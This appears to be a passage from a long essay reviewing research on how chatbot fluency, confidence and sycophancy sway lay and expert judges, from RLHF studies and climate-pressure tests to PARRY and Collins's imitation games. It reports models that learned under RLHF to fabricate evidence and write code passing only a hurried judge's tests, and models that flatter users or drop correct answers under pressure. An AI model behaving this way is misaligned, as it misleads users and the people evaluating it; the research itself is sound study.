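A conversational manner seems to have a similar effect on ordinary users. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) report much the same result in the title of their paper, *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search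 with ChatGPT*. In a study of 24 participants at Aalborg University, confident wording generally made a chatbot seem more competent, but some participants became sceptical when it sounded very sure and could not back up what it said.

Developers can strengthen these effects without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more of the kinds of answer they liked. If raters like confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge computer programs and answers to questions about long passages, produced by models before and after such training. The judges had only a few minutes for each item.

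Training the models made the judges approve more of their answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that the judges approved rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and sometimes made up evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried judge would try. The people who judged the programs knew how to program, but that skill was not enough to stop them from approving faulty programs under that time limit.

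An increase of that size makes approval much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so that each approval doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If the judge still approves 80% of correct answers but now approves 64% of wrong ones, an approval multiplies the odds by only 1.25. The models that Wen and colleagues used were small and are now old, and an expert with a whole afternoon is in a better position than their judges were. But training on people's approval rewards a model of any size for winning it, and a judge can't feel whether an answer is convincing because it is right or because training selected for convincing answers.

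### Readers who knew the subject

Credibility ratings can be hard to interpret even when readers know the subject, for example if they rate a fluent chatbot that makes errors about as credible as a curt, accurate one.

The readers may have overlooked the fluent chatbot's errors. Or they may have noticed the errors and marked it down, but marked the other chatbot down just as much for being curt. In that case, fluency made up for the errors. Asking readers to underline every false sentence would show which ones noticed the errors.

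Which of these happened, however, makes little difference to anyone who has to act on such ratings, because either way the ratings do not distinguish the accurate chatbot from the inaccurate one. An expert who says "I found it credible" after an interview has given this kind of rating, and it may reflect the quality of both the prose and the content, in proportions that even the expert does not know.

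In *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten experts to judge the accuracy of chatbots' answers separately from their style. They recruited the experts from their own networks, in fields from toxicology and quantum information to opera and ballroom dancing. Most of the experts had a doctorate or a medical degree. Each wrote five common questions and five niche ones, then graded answers from ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for search, on scales from 1 to 5. The experts knew that machines had written the answers and could not ask follow-up questions. The survey took about an hour.

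The answers scored 4.5 on average for coherence, with little variation. Accuracy varied much more. The experts put 111 of the 200 answers in the top two categories and 38 in the bottom two, and seven of the ten experts gave at least one answer the lowest possible score. The toxicologist had asked about one kind of acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, and noticed that ChatGPT had listed the causes of the other kind. The dancer noticed that YouChat had described the wrong waltz. Another answer credited the American Thyroid Association with a blanket recommendation on biopsies, which the expert said the association does not make. A lay reader would have found all of these answers plausible, but the good prose did not stop the experts from seeing the errors.

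It is harder to know how much the experts missed. Only one expert graded each answer, and only once, so the study has no measure of reliability. The experts also used the scale in very different ways. Asked whether Maria Callas was American, ChatGPT said no and YouChat said yes, and both mentioned her Greek citizenship. The opera expert gave ChatGPT's answer 1 for accuracy and YouChat's 2. Answers that scored higher for coherence and conciseness also tended to score higher for accuracy. The better-written answers may have been more accurate, or good writing may have raised their accuracy scores. We can't tell which from the ratings, because the same expert gave all the ratings for each answer.

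One error was missed at first and discovered by accident. The neuroscientist gave full marks for accuracy to a YouChat answer that cited a specific journal article. Peskoff, Stewart and the neuroscientist all searched for the article but could not find it, and it was apparently invented. Chatbots that search the web now cite real pages much more often than those of early 2023 did, but a real page may still not support the sentence that cites it.

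References are persuasive even when they are bad. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three researchers in communication technology evaluate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Two other members of the team assessed the same answers before reading the evaluators' comments. Each answer came from a fresh session, so this study also involved no conversation. The questions covered topics such as the Oscars, Portuguese health policy and the rights of bus passengers, so the evaluators were academics used to reading critically but not domain experts on most of what they read.

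The raters tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. One complained that an answer was "too brief" although it was clear and complete. They still rated answers well for credibility and clarity when the references were out of date, irrelevant or impossible to open. The chatbots differed greatly in how much text and how many references they supplied. When asked what a passenger can claim for a delayed bus, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat wrote 386. Oliveira and colleagues judged that the extra words did not improve the information.

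In the last of three rounds, the team asked about things that did not exist, to see whether the evaluators would notice when a chatbot treated them as real. One question was about a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the area. The list was speculation, since there was no charter to compare with, yet none of the evaluators objected to it. The correct first sentence may have reassured them about the rest. If so, people who test a model with a trick question could miss errors that come after a correct first sentence.

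The three evaluators also disagreed a good deal. When they scored the relevance of an answer about a train journey, one evaluator gave the lowest score because the answer lacked a timetable, another gave a middling score for nearly the same reason, and the third gave full marks without comment. Even when all three gave the same score, their reasons sometimes differed.

I would be wrong to treat this as a controlled test of length.

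Oliveira and colleagues did not vary the number of words or references while keeping the content the same, and they changed both the questions and the evaluation form from round to round. Because the study had three evaluators, all members of the research team, it is best read as a close description of how intelligent people make mistakes when they check prose at length. The evaluators knew they were meant to find errors, which makes the errors they missed more striking.

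### Physicians given wrong advice

Medicine provides the best evidence on trained professionals, because researchers can plant an error and measure its effect on diagnosis. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, which they released in 2025 and published in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning among Physicians Trained in AI Literacy*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

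Each physician worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was roughly twice as large.

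Some of that difference may come from missing good advice rather than from being harmed by bad advice, because the comparison group had sound advice on all six cases and no group worked without advice. Both groups read equally fluent text, so the trial cannot show that fluency was to blame. It does show that many physicians remained vulnerable to errors in a well-written recommendation despite their medical training and a course on the weaknesses of these systems. They knew the advice came from a language model, and they read it without questioning the model at length.

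Other trials found similar effects. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. Bubeck had valued GPT-4's ability to explain its answers. Explanations do give an expert more to check, but they can also make the expert more likely to agree with the model.

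Pathologists did much better in a trial of a system that reads images of lung tissue. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), they made 5,264 readings with the system's help. In 477 of these they corrected a diagnosis that they had got wrong without it, and in only 12 did they clearly adopt one of its errors. The second figure is low partly because the system was usually right, so a better measure is how often they went along with it when it was wrong. The pathologists could also look at the tissue again, an advantage that Qazi's physicians lacked to some extent and that a reader of a chatbot's essay may lack altogether.

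### What expertise protects against

Experts seem to resist one kind of irrelevant detail that impresses other people. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the argument. The remark made bad explanations more satisfying to lay readers and to students on a neuroscience course. It did not have that effect on experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it. The explanations were only a few sentences long and were written by people rather than a language model, but the result fits what the toxicologist and the dancer did. Experts who know what an answer should look like can see when a fluent one does not match.

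The students had learned enough to recognise the vocabulary but apparently not enough to see that it added nothing, and a term's teaching did little to change that. A scientist who questions a model about a neighbouring field may be misled as easily as the students were, while feeling as confident as an expert. The same person can be an expert on one question in a conversation and a well-read outsider on the next, without noticing the change.

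Even in their own field, experts can miss errors that resemble something correct. Schwartz's polished but wrong draft contained a formula of the right kind for the wrong physical system, which is harder to spot than a formula of the wrong kind. Expertise also helps less with claims about things people don't memorize, such as whether a particular article exists or what is in the latest edition of a guideline. Before an expert grades an answer, an evaluator can remove some style cues by cutting the headings and evening out the tone, but this wouldn't have helped the neuroscientist, who needed to look up the article.

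## Experiments on flattery and agreement in long conversations

A chatbot can adjust the content of its answers to the person asking. This could distort an expert's verdict if the model's answers move towards what the expert believes and the expert then rates them higher than equally good answers that disagree. The effect would be weaker if the model didn't adapt its answers, or if the expert could recognise a mistake when the model repeated it back.

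On contested questions, experts often can't recognise when a model is agreeing with a mistake, because the mistake is their own. Suppose an expert asks 20 such questions and holds the right view on 16 of them. One model infers the expert's view from the wording of each question and repeats it, so the expert marks all 20 answers correct. Another model understands the field better than the expert and answers all 20 correctly, but the expert marks only 16 of its answers correct. The expert therefore prefers the first model, which has shown only that it can infer the expert's views. This can happen even when the expert is neither vain nor careless, because without an answer key experts can only mark answers against their own opinions. Any pleasure they take in hearing those opinions confirmed is an additional source of bias.

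### Whether the model changes to suit the questioner

In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published tests of 33 leading models on climate science. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that the models explained established facts accurately 88–96% of the time, and that climate scientists judged their longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. In a further experiment, the researchers disputed answers that 15 of the models had got right. They began with plain disagreement, then claimed expertise, and finally offered made-up evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

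Every model gave way on some answers, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), and the researchers could push some models into endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. The fall in accuracy was far too small for eight in ten of all answers to have changed. The experiment is limited in what it can show about experts, because most of the changes came before anyone claimed any expertise. That claim and the made-up evidence together account for only about two in ten of the changes.

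The models were also worse at weighing evidence than at stating facts. Even the strongest models were right only 71–77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. The models averaged 33.8%, about what guessing would give, when asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. This may be partly why they gave way, since a model that weighs evidence badly will have trouble telling a good objection from a bad one, even if it can explain the accepted view well.

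The UNESCO report does not break down this experiment's results by model, so Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, ran a small version on three popular chatbots. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes 27 conversations about three false climate claims, using the same kinds of pressure. None of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying the claim was false in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those it stopped when Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist.

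That looks like deference to expertise, but ChatGPT may have been responding partly to persistence, because the claim to be a scientist seems to have come after a plain objection. Nine conversations are too few to separate the two effects. Illingworth also knew which chatbot had written each reply when judging it.

Researchers at the University of Arizona got much lower figures with a different kind of pressure. They repeated a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, to a model many times within one conversation. The seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, according to *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026). The university's announcement of the study lists GPT-3.5 as the most vulnerable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics.

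Some of the models rejected the statement in one exchange, accepted it in a later one and then rejected it again. The researchers called this "reverberation". An expert's opinion of such a model could depend on when the conversation ended.

### Why the rates differ so widely

The gap seems to exist mainly because the researchers measured different things. Progress in AI doesn't explain it, since the Arizona models are old and did better than UNESCO's leading ones. Two other studies show how much the choice of measure matters. In SycEval, which the United Nations University has summarised, researchers contradicted the answers of three models. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, researchers challenged four models' answers to 237 exam questions in three rounds. No human judge in any of these studies formed a view of the model through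 free conversation.

| Source | Pressure on the model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath, on UNESCO and UCL | Disagreement, claimed expertise, made-up evidence | Fall in accuracy | 31–35 percentage points |
| Hedrih, on Arizona | The same false statement, repeated | Responses that affirm it | 0.08–12.3% |
| United Nations University, on SycEval | Contradiction of the model's answer | Sycophantic responses, including changes for the better | 58% |
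| Nursing examination study | Challenges to the model's answer | Answers changed in the first round | 32–36% |

The Arizona researchers counted single responses, and a long conversation contains many of them. If a model affirms a falsehood in 12.3% of its responses, and each response is independent of the others, it has a 73% chance of doing so at least once in ten responses. At a rate of 0.08%, the chance is less than 1%. The worst Arizona result may therefore be no milder than the UNESCO result, but the best is clearly milder.

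The Arizona figure also includes only responses that affirm the falsehood. If a model replies "scientists still debate this", it has abandoned the right answer without affirming the wrong one. Illingworth would have counted that reply as giving way, but the Arizona researchers might not have. The kind of pressure also matters, because merely repeating that a square has five sides gives no reason to believe it, whereas a claimed qualification or a citation looks like a reason even when it is false.

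SycEval's headline rate is high because it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which occurred in 44% of responses. Only 15% went from right to wrong. The corrections help a student who wants correct answers, but for an evaluator they are the Clever Hans problem again, because an expert mostly objects to wrong answers, and the objection itself is a cue to the model that its answer was wrong.

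In the nursing study, the objections carried no such information. After three rounds, GPT-4o had dropped 41 right answers and corrected 18 wrong ones, while Gemini 2.0 Pro had dropped 43 and corrected 10. Gemini had been the most accurate of the four models at the start, with about 204 of the 237 questions right, so it had more right answers to drop and fewer wrong ones to correct. A more accurate model can therefore look less steady than a less accurate one if researchers count only the right answers each one dropped.

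### What a claim of expertise does

To find out whether models defer to experts in particular, researchers have to change only who is speaking. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections, which tested reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. They told the models that a number of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. They chose that answer at random, so it was right about half the time, but the models had no way to know this.

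| | Followed nine experts who were wrong | Followed nine language models that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. The models got 10–12% of the reading questions wrong without any advice, and nine mistaken experts roughly tripled that error rate. The figures were highest for the moral questions, but the models also disagreed with the answer key more often on those without advice.

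Bajaj and Tiganj could also see the probabilities that one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned to "yes" and "no". On the reading questions, nine experts who were wrong shifted the log-odds towards their answer by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. Nine language models multiplied them by about 40, and nine friends by about 10. A model can keep its original answer after a shift as large as the experts' only if it gave that answer an extremely high probability at the start. This suggests that experts change a model's answer mainly on questions where it was less certain, which are the ones where an evaluator most wants to know what it would have answered by itself.

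A single expert had less effect. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the four models changed their original answers in 7–13% of cases. But when they did, they sided with the expert 81–95% of the time. When a friend replaced the expert, they more often sided with the other language model.

The experts in this experiment were third parties mentioned in the prompt, not the person typing. The models gave one-word answers, and there was no conversation. A physicist who writes "I've worked on this for thirty years" might influence a model more or less than a line about unnamed experts does.

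There are several other reasons to suspect that a model agrees more readily with a declared expert than with a novice. A novice who asks what causes a disease usually has no view for the model to agree with, but a specialist who asks whether a particular mechanism isn't a better explanation, given the latest trial, has already revealed one. Specialists also ask about narrow topics, and the Arizona models were easier to mislead on obscure ones. And specialists support their objections with arguments and references, which are probably more likely to change a model's answer than "I don't think that's right".

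Deferring to experts is usually sensible because they are right more often than other people. In an evaluation, however, deference hides whether the model understands the subject. Experts can check for it by asking questions with planted errors. None of these researchers compared how the same model treated a real specialist and a real novice in a long conversation, so an "expert effect" in such conversations is still inferred from separate pieces of evidence.

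### Warmth without pressure

Training can also make a model more agreeable before any user has objected to anything. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models to sound warmer and tested them on questions with known answers, including medical ones. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to endorse a false belief the user expressed, especially when the user sounded sad. Models retrained to sound cold did not lose accuracy in the same way, so retraining alone does not explain the errors.

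The result suggests that friendliness and accuracy can conflict, and that the conflict gets worse as a conversation becomes personal, as Dawkins's had by the time he told Claude about his sleepless night. But this retraining was narrow, and a company that wants a friendly chatbot can also train it for accuracy, so the result doesn't imply that every friendly model is unreliable. An expert judging what two models understand should not favour one because it is better company.

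### Whether agreement changes the verdict

The best evidence that agreement sways experts comes from a study of peer review that predates chatbots. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 reviewers for a journal of behavioural psychology to assess a manuscript about the effects of reward. Every copy described the same procedure, but the results supported the theory that the reviewers generally favoured in some copies, contradicted it in others, and were mixed or missing in the rest. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the method 4.2 on average when the results supported the theory and 2.4 when they contradicted it.

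Mahoney had also accidentally left a small inconsistency in the manuscript. About 70% of the reviewers with unwelcome results noticed it, but only a quarter of those with welcome results did. The groups were small, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference suggests that agreement makes experts check less as well as score more generously. This matters for interviews with a model because the expert depends on catching its errors.

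Jonathan Koehler found a similar effect in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). In one study he led graduate students in the sciences to form beliefs about invented issues and then had them assess research reports. In another he surveyed working scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated the quality of reports higher when the findings agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with strong beliefs.

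The effect was also larger for broad judgements, such as the overall quality of a method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had properly assigned people to groups at random. Whether a model understands an expert's field is a very broad judgement. An expert has less room for leniency when judging whether the third step of a derivation follows from the second.

Koehler also partly defended the scientists. If someone has good grounds for a belief, a study that contradicts it is more likely than usual to contain a mistake, so trusting that study less is reasonable. The same reasoning seems to apply to language models. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions in a field correctly. A model that understands the field and always answers correctly will agree with the expert 90% of the time, while a model that guesses will agree 50% of the time. Each agreement therefore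 multiplies by 1.8 the odds that the model understands the field rather than guesses.

But this works only if the model's answer doesn't depend on the expert's opinion. Suppose the ignorant model copies the expert's view on 80% of the questions, because their wording reveals it, and guesses on the rest. It now agrees 90% of the time too (80% from copying, plus half of the remaining 20%). Agreement then multiplies the odds by 1, so it provides no evidence. Koehler's defence therefore works much better for peer review than for an interview with a chatbot, because a published study's results don't depend on who is reading them.

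### How people rate an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 lay participants, some of whom chatted briefly with a model about a quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked with a flattering version became surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends than those who talked with a non-flattering version.

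The participants rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted that model more, and were more willing to use it again. Yet they thought the two versions were about equally objective. In a comment on research of this kind, published by Science Media Centre Spain, a specialist described the preference as the most worrying part, because people trust the system despite its effect on their judgement. For an evaluator, the objectivity rating is more troubling, because judges can try to allow for bias only if they notice it, and these participants apparently did not.

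In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people talk briefly about political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. The agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and the challenging ones had the opposite effect.

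Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which usually occur together. The one-sided choice of facts made people more certain, while the validation made them enjoy the conversation. Deleting the compliments from a sycophantic model's transcript would therefore make it less enjoyable for the expert to read, but the model would still have left out the evidence against the expert's position. An omission is also harder to notice than praise, since nothing in the transcript is false.

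High ratings don't require agreement either. Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had 3,996 lay people discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for it or against it. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative. This isn't sycophancy, because the model was trying to persuade participants rather than going along with their views. But a rating of "informative" evidently doesn't guarantee that the information is sound.

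### An experiment that points the other way

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether a flattering model makes people's choices worse and found that on average it did not. Their 1,500 participants each did ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and updating a belief on new evidence. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some talked with an ordinary chatbot, and some talked with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

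The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the participant's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Even so, talking with it moved people away from their first leaning. The choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than when such people decided alone. In tasks with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

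The likely explanation is that the chatbot still told people things they had not considered. Suppose it gives eight arguments for a person's leaning and five against, which is close to the average ratio in the experiment. If the person had already thought of six of the eight and none of the five, they hear two new arguments for their leaning and five against it, so a lopsided answer can still push them towards the middle.

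The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the participant's leaning. It moved participants towards the middle less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it did not make their choices more extreme than those of people who had no chatbot. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

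Before reporting these results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences to predict them. About 82% expected the chatbot to push people's choices further apart, and only 2.4% predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring choices together and that more sycophancy would work against this. Senior and junior researchers made similar predictions, as did economists and computer scientists. They were forecasting an experiment, not judging a model in conversation, but their predictions are a clear case of reliability without validity, because most of the experts agreed with one another and were wrong.

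### How all of these findings can hold

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly measured people's decisions, but an evaluator needs to know what people conclude about the model. A biologist might leave a long conversation with more balanced views about a hypothesis and still overestimate the model's understanding. People in the experiment also became more confident that they had chosen well, including in tasks where nobody could check whether they had.

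The studies disagree about what people like largely because they compared different chatbots. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that held back from flattery, and Rathje and colleagues compared agreeable chatbots with ones that argued back. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, already fairly sycophantic, with an exaggerated one. All three results are consistent with people liking a chatbot more as it becomes more agreeable, up to a point, and then liking it less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to that point. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average one.

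If that is right, moderate agreement with a few objections mixed in is a greater danger to an expert's verdict than obvious flattery. It looks like the conversation of an intelligent colleague, whereas an expert told that their question is the most brilliant anyone has ever asked may well become suspicious.

The topic also matters. Most people care about having been right in a quarrel or about gun control, but care little about how they allocated an imaginary portfolio. The participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks could earn money from good choices, so they had a reason to want useful advice more than comfort. Both motives can be present when an expert interviews a model. A chemist who asks about a routine synthesis mostly wants to know whether the answer is right. If the same chemist asks about a theory they have worked on for twenty years, they are more likely to care about having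 been right, as people do about gun control.

### Which steps researchers have tested on experts

The evidence that models change their answers to suit the questioner comes mostly from scripted prompts and answer keys. The "experts" in these tests were labels or false claims, and a real specialist would object more selectively and be right more often. The evidence that agreement raises a judge's marks includes Mahoney's and Koehler's tests of scientists, but those scientists were reading reports of research by people. The experiments with chatbots tested lay people in short conversations, mostly on subjects where no participant was an authority. The claim that a specialist will credit a model with more understanding because it agreed is therefore an extrapolation.

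The effect could be weaker in specialists, because they can check a claim against what they know and many now expect chatbots to flatter. It could also be stronger, because specialists hold firmer views than most people, reveal more of those views in their questions, and are making the kind of broad judgement on which Koehler found the most bias.

An experiment could test fairly directly whether agreement sways experts' judgement of a model. Researchers would recruit specialists who had already taken public positions on a current dispute in their field, and secretly assign each of them to a model that leaned towards their side or the other. Both versions would be equally accurate on questions outside the dispute. After a few hours of free conversation, each specialist would rate how well the model understood the field as a whole and list the errors they had found. If the specialists whose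 model agreed with them gave higher ratings and listed fewer errors on the undisputed questions, the difference would measure how much agreement alone had improved their verdict.

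## Blind tests of whether experts can tell who is answering

An expert who doesn't know which answers came from a machine cannot mark them up or down for that reason. In the simplest blind test, experts read answers to the same questions from a specialist and an impostor, either a machine or a person from outside the field, and say which is which. The impostor passes if the experts do no better than guessing. Turing originally proposed a test of this form, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart.

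The questioner in Turing's test needed no special knowledge, but in 2003 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version in which the judge is an expert. A leading scientist would pose problems to a hidden colleague from the same field and to a hidden computer, and ask both for explanations and theories. The computer would pass if the judge could not identify the colleague more often than chance. Because the questions would stay within one field, such as astrophysics or molecular biology, the computer would not have to pass as a person in everyday conversation. Researchers had tried parts of this design three decades earlier, on a program much simpler than any language model.

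### A program that played a paranoid patient

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford wrote PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient in typed interviews. PARRY compared each of the interviewer's sentences with stored patterns and classed it as hostile, friendly or neutral. Insults raised a number for anger, threats raised a number for fear, and a number for mistrust rose with both. PARRY then picked a prewritten reply from a list that suited the topic and the current numbers. If no pattern matched, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued with the topic or changed the subject.

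Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, had eight psychiatrists each interview a real patient and the program PARRY by teletype, for 30 to 40 minutes at a time, and rate how paranoid each reply sounded. Nobody had told them that a patient might be a program, though some suspected that the computer was doing more than passing on messages. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts. Of the 41 judges, 20 found the patient more paranoid, 15 found PARRY more paranoid and 6 rated them equal. The ratings were not arbitrary, because the judges mostly rated a version of PARRY with delusions about gangsters as more paranoid than the patients and a milder version as less paranoid.

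The interviewers' recorded comments help explain how such a simple program could pass for a patient in half-hour interviews with specialists. When PARRY failed to follow a question, they found a clinical reason for its reply. One psychiatrist noticed that an answer was unrelated to the question and suggested that the patient had "become so defensive about the underworld he's decided not to answer directly". In earlier informal trials, three clinicians had taken failures of this kind for signs of brain damage. Paranoia is unusually easy for a program that understands little to imitate, because evasion and abrupt changes of subject fit the condition. The psychiatrists' training may even have made the program harder for them to detect, by supplying explanations that a lay reader would not have had.

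Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, tested whether psychiatrists could pick out the program if they knew that one was there. They sent pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 chose correctly. Colby and Hilf then repeated the test with 100 members of a computing society, who might be expected to recognize a program, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both results are about what guessing would produce. But with only 41 replies, the psychiatrists' result is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 66%.

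The transcripts contained few questions that could have exposed a program, because the interviewers had not been trying to expose one. This was deliberate, since Colby and colleagues had found that judges who knew about the computer tried to catch it out instead of asking about the patient's state of mind. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if people who knew both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing. Fifty years later, when a machine is reported to have fooled experts, it still matters a great deal whether they were looking for a machine when they chose their questions.

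### A sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, first interviewed physicists searching for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, in 1972. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years attending nearly all their conferences. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he found that he could discuss the technical issues fluently with them. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) calls this interactional expertise, the ability to talk like a specialist in a field without practising it. He contrasts it with contributory expertise, which belongs to people who do the work. He argues that people with interactional expertise can make sound technical judgements, so they are doing more than imitating specialists well. He points out that managers of large scientific projects and many peer reviewers judge work they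 have never done.

Collins tested his claim in an experiment that *Nature* reported in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another specialist, under rules that banned mathematical questions. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and two took Collins for the physicist.

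The result is striking, but it rests on very little evidence. Suppose specialists could tell Collins from a physicist 70% of the time. In more than a quarter of tests with nine judges, five or fewer would choose correctly, which would look like guessing. It would take about 50 independent judgements to have a good chance of showing that they were not guessing. All nine judges also read the same fourteen answers, a problem that more judges would not have solved. If the other physicist answered less well than usual, or the seven questions happened to suit Collins, every judge saw the same misleading evidence.

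Other experiments support the general idea better than this one. Collins and his colleagues tested how well blind people could pass as sighted and how well sighted people could pass as blind. Blind people talk with sighted people all their lives, while few sighted people spend much time talking with blind people. The blind participants succeeded 86% of the time, and the sighted participants 13%. The blind participants had evidently learned from conversation how sighted people describe what they see.

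In 2015 Collins arranged a second game because he suspected that his expertise had faded. He had been attending only about one meeting a year. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes the game's eight new questions, such as why someone might build a detector underground. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers received the 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1, for someone who did not know the field, to 4, for someone who did, so a perfect total for eight answers was 32.

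| Markers | Gravitational-wave physicists' answers | Collins's answers | Other physicists' answers | Social scientists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Two physicists from another university | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The specialists put Collins two points behind their colleagues and six ahead of the other physicists. The social scientists who did not know his work hardly distinguished between the respondents. Of the two physicists from another university, who worked on optics and particle physics, one gave the specialists 25 points and everyone else 18 or 19, while the other's marks were close to random. Two markers are too few to show how well physicists in general would do, but a physicist can clearly fail to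 recognise a specialist in a neighbouring field.

Collins also marked the answers, four months after writing his own, and recognised only two of his. He gave himself 28 and the gravitational-wave physicists 23. He was sure the physicists were wrong about the underground detector. After many inquiries, he learned that his explanation had been correct a decade earlier but that physicists in the field had since changed their minds. An expert with similarly outdated knowledge would mark down a model for giving the current answer.

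The ban on mathematics drew the sharpest criticism. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and his colleague Robert Evans, the reviewer objected that anyone could unmask a sociologist by setting a mathematical problem. Collins and Evans had argued that many physicists don't need mathematics, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who had passed the test. The second game is some evidence against this, because the physicists from other fields gave much weaker answers than Collins did. But they were answering questions in words, and a referee may have to check a derivation. Collins had shown that he understood the part of the field the questions covered.

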